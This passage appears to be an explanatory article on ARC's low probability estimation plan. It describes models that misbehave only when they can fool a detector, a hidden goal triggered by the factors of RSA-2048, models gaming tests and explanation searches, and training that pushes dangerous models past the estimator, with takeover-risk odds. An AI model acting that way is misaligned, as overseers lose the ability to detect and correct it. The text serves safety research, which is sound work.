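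Christiano answered a related question by dividing the work into phases. ARC is now studying computations, where every question has an exact meaning, and will later move to observable events that are still easy to define. The hard part is referring to things that have no good definition, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. He has ideas for this but calls them far from a complete story.

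ARC suggests building the detector from several copies of a model such as GPT-5, which would carefully investigate each output. It concedes that a smarter model could fool this detector.

Occasional random mistakes by the detector would do little damage. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million and the detector misses a random 1% of cases, the estimate is only 1% too low. But if the model misbehaves only when it can fool the detector, Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] is 0, and even a perfect estimator would return 0. ARC hoped that anomaly detection would catch such cases, but it has mostly paused that work. The detector also gives π more to explain, because the estimate depends on both the model and the detector.

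Randomized details, implicit definitions and an adversarial search all make it more plausible that the distribution covers deployment. They might be enough for a signal like the 2032 articles. For RSA-2048, they are enough only if a person or a search finds the right condition.

Deployment also involves more than a single input. When an audience member raised this, Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover long interactions and calls to tools such as Python, and that this sounds "scarily ambitious". Readers of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the plan extends to models that keep learning after release and to groups of models that interact for a long time. A certificate for one set of weights would not cover the model after those weights change.

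The main reason to think an adequate explanation exists is the no-coincidence principle. ARC hopes to find the explanation by following training step by step, but it has not yet done this even for a network with 432 parameters. An outsider given a finished explanation would also have no efficient way to confirm it.

One reader asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't also learn to game the search for explanations. Christiano replied that ARC would judge any proposed algorithm by whether it would still detect and penalize bad behavior in a scheming model that was trying to get a good score. This requirement is sensible, but the algorithm doesn't exist yet.

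Wu, Lecomte and colleagues got useful estimates for random networks at probabilities of about two in a million, and QLD beat ordinary sampling on small language models. In both cases the researchers could check the estimates against billions of runs. That check is impossible at a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁸, so confidence in the estimate's accuracy would have to come from theory.

Matolcsi considers accuracy the most serious problem. He asks how one would estimate the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because a story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways.

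He also worries that training on the estimate would make it less reliable. If G underestimates the risk for some models, selecting models with low estimates will favor those. Suppose 1% of the candidate models are dangerous, and G gives low scores to a tenth of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. Then about 0.2% of the low-scoring models are dangerous, so selecting from them lowers the risk. But if training changes dangerous models until G gives them low scores, this benefit disappears.

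### Rare harm and hidden goals

The five premises support a conclusion about harm. To conclude that a model has no hidden goal, one would also have to assume that any such goal would cause the defined harm often enough on D to raise the estimate above the limit.

The RSA model violates this assumption. If a developer uses it for only one month and nobody factors the number during that time, a certificate of low risk for that month would be true even though the model had its hidden goal throughout. A goal could also lead to actions that the detector doesn't count as catastrophic, such as quietly collecting money.

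A model with no hidden goal might also cause a disaster, for example by misreading a decimal point in a prescription. Low probability estimation should detect this kind of danger too, so it is useful even if it can't determine whether a model has a hidden goal. For many purposes, a developer only needs to know what the model will do. But a low estimate is reassuring only while deployment stays within what D covers, whereas a model without a hidden goal would not become treacherous when a particular number appeared, even outside D.

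A stronger certificate would cover many distributions at once:

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ for every distribution D in a large family.

If the family included every condition describable in, say, a page of text, it would include "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". The model would then fail, because its chance of causing harm under that condition is close to 1. ARC's proposal to search for the worst distribution attempts to provide a certificate of this kind. Such a certificate would rule out any goal that leads to detectable harm under some condition in the family, which is about as close as a statement about behavior can come to ruling out a hidden goal. But failing to find a condition that triggers harm wouldn't prove that none exists.

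Certifying directly that a model lacks a goal would require a formal definition of a goal, which ARC isn't trying to provide. If a model had the goal of taking over, this would show up only in the estimated probabilities of particular events.

### What ARC's researchers and critics expect

In August 2026, Christiano gave odds for several parts of the plan in *Returning to ARC*.

| Claim | Christiano's estimate |
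|---|---|
| All computational phenomena have good explanations | Very likely |
| Explaining what a neural network does is not much harder than training it to do so | Less than 50% |
| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |
| Existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |

The first two are his main bets, and the 10% is lower than the odds for either because it also requires success with real data and in time. By his definition, achieving the most ambitious goals requires ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. The methods must also work for models trained on real-world data, by separating what a model learns about its environment from how it computes. The explanations must give estimates as accurate as ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions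 that sampling can't settle but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

This definition doesn't include a certificate that a model has no hidden goals. Christiano is convinced that success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but accepts that this shouldn't be obvious to others. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

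ARC has not announced a solution to the RSA problem since then. Its newest blog posts cover the matching sampling principle and the contest on random networks, and Christiano's replies to readers mostly describe work that ARC still has to do.

In his post on low probability estimation, Matolcsi is pessimistic about the method becoming useful in the form ARC is pursuing. He is more hopeful about much simpler tools that researchers could use as a training signal, where a number can help even if it isn't a true probability. He is also more hopeful about anomaly detection, which he thinks might produce useful techniques without solving the hardest cases.

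Hilton defends a more limited goal than Christiano's. He thinks the best reason for the research is that it could produce a formal framework for heuristic arguments that can be convincingly applied to neural networks. He thinks such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms would be, even if the current plans for using it turn out to be wrong. One of the objections that concern him most is that tiny estimates get lost in the noise.

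Low probability estimation with formally defined inputs and a formally defined catastrophe was the only application Hilton and his colleagues could think of that might work without facts about the outside world. They did not find it especially compelling. Even there, the model would have learned from real data, and it was unclear whether one could explain a formally defined event without facts about that data.
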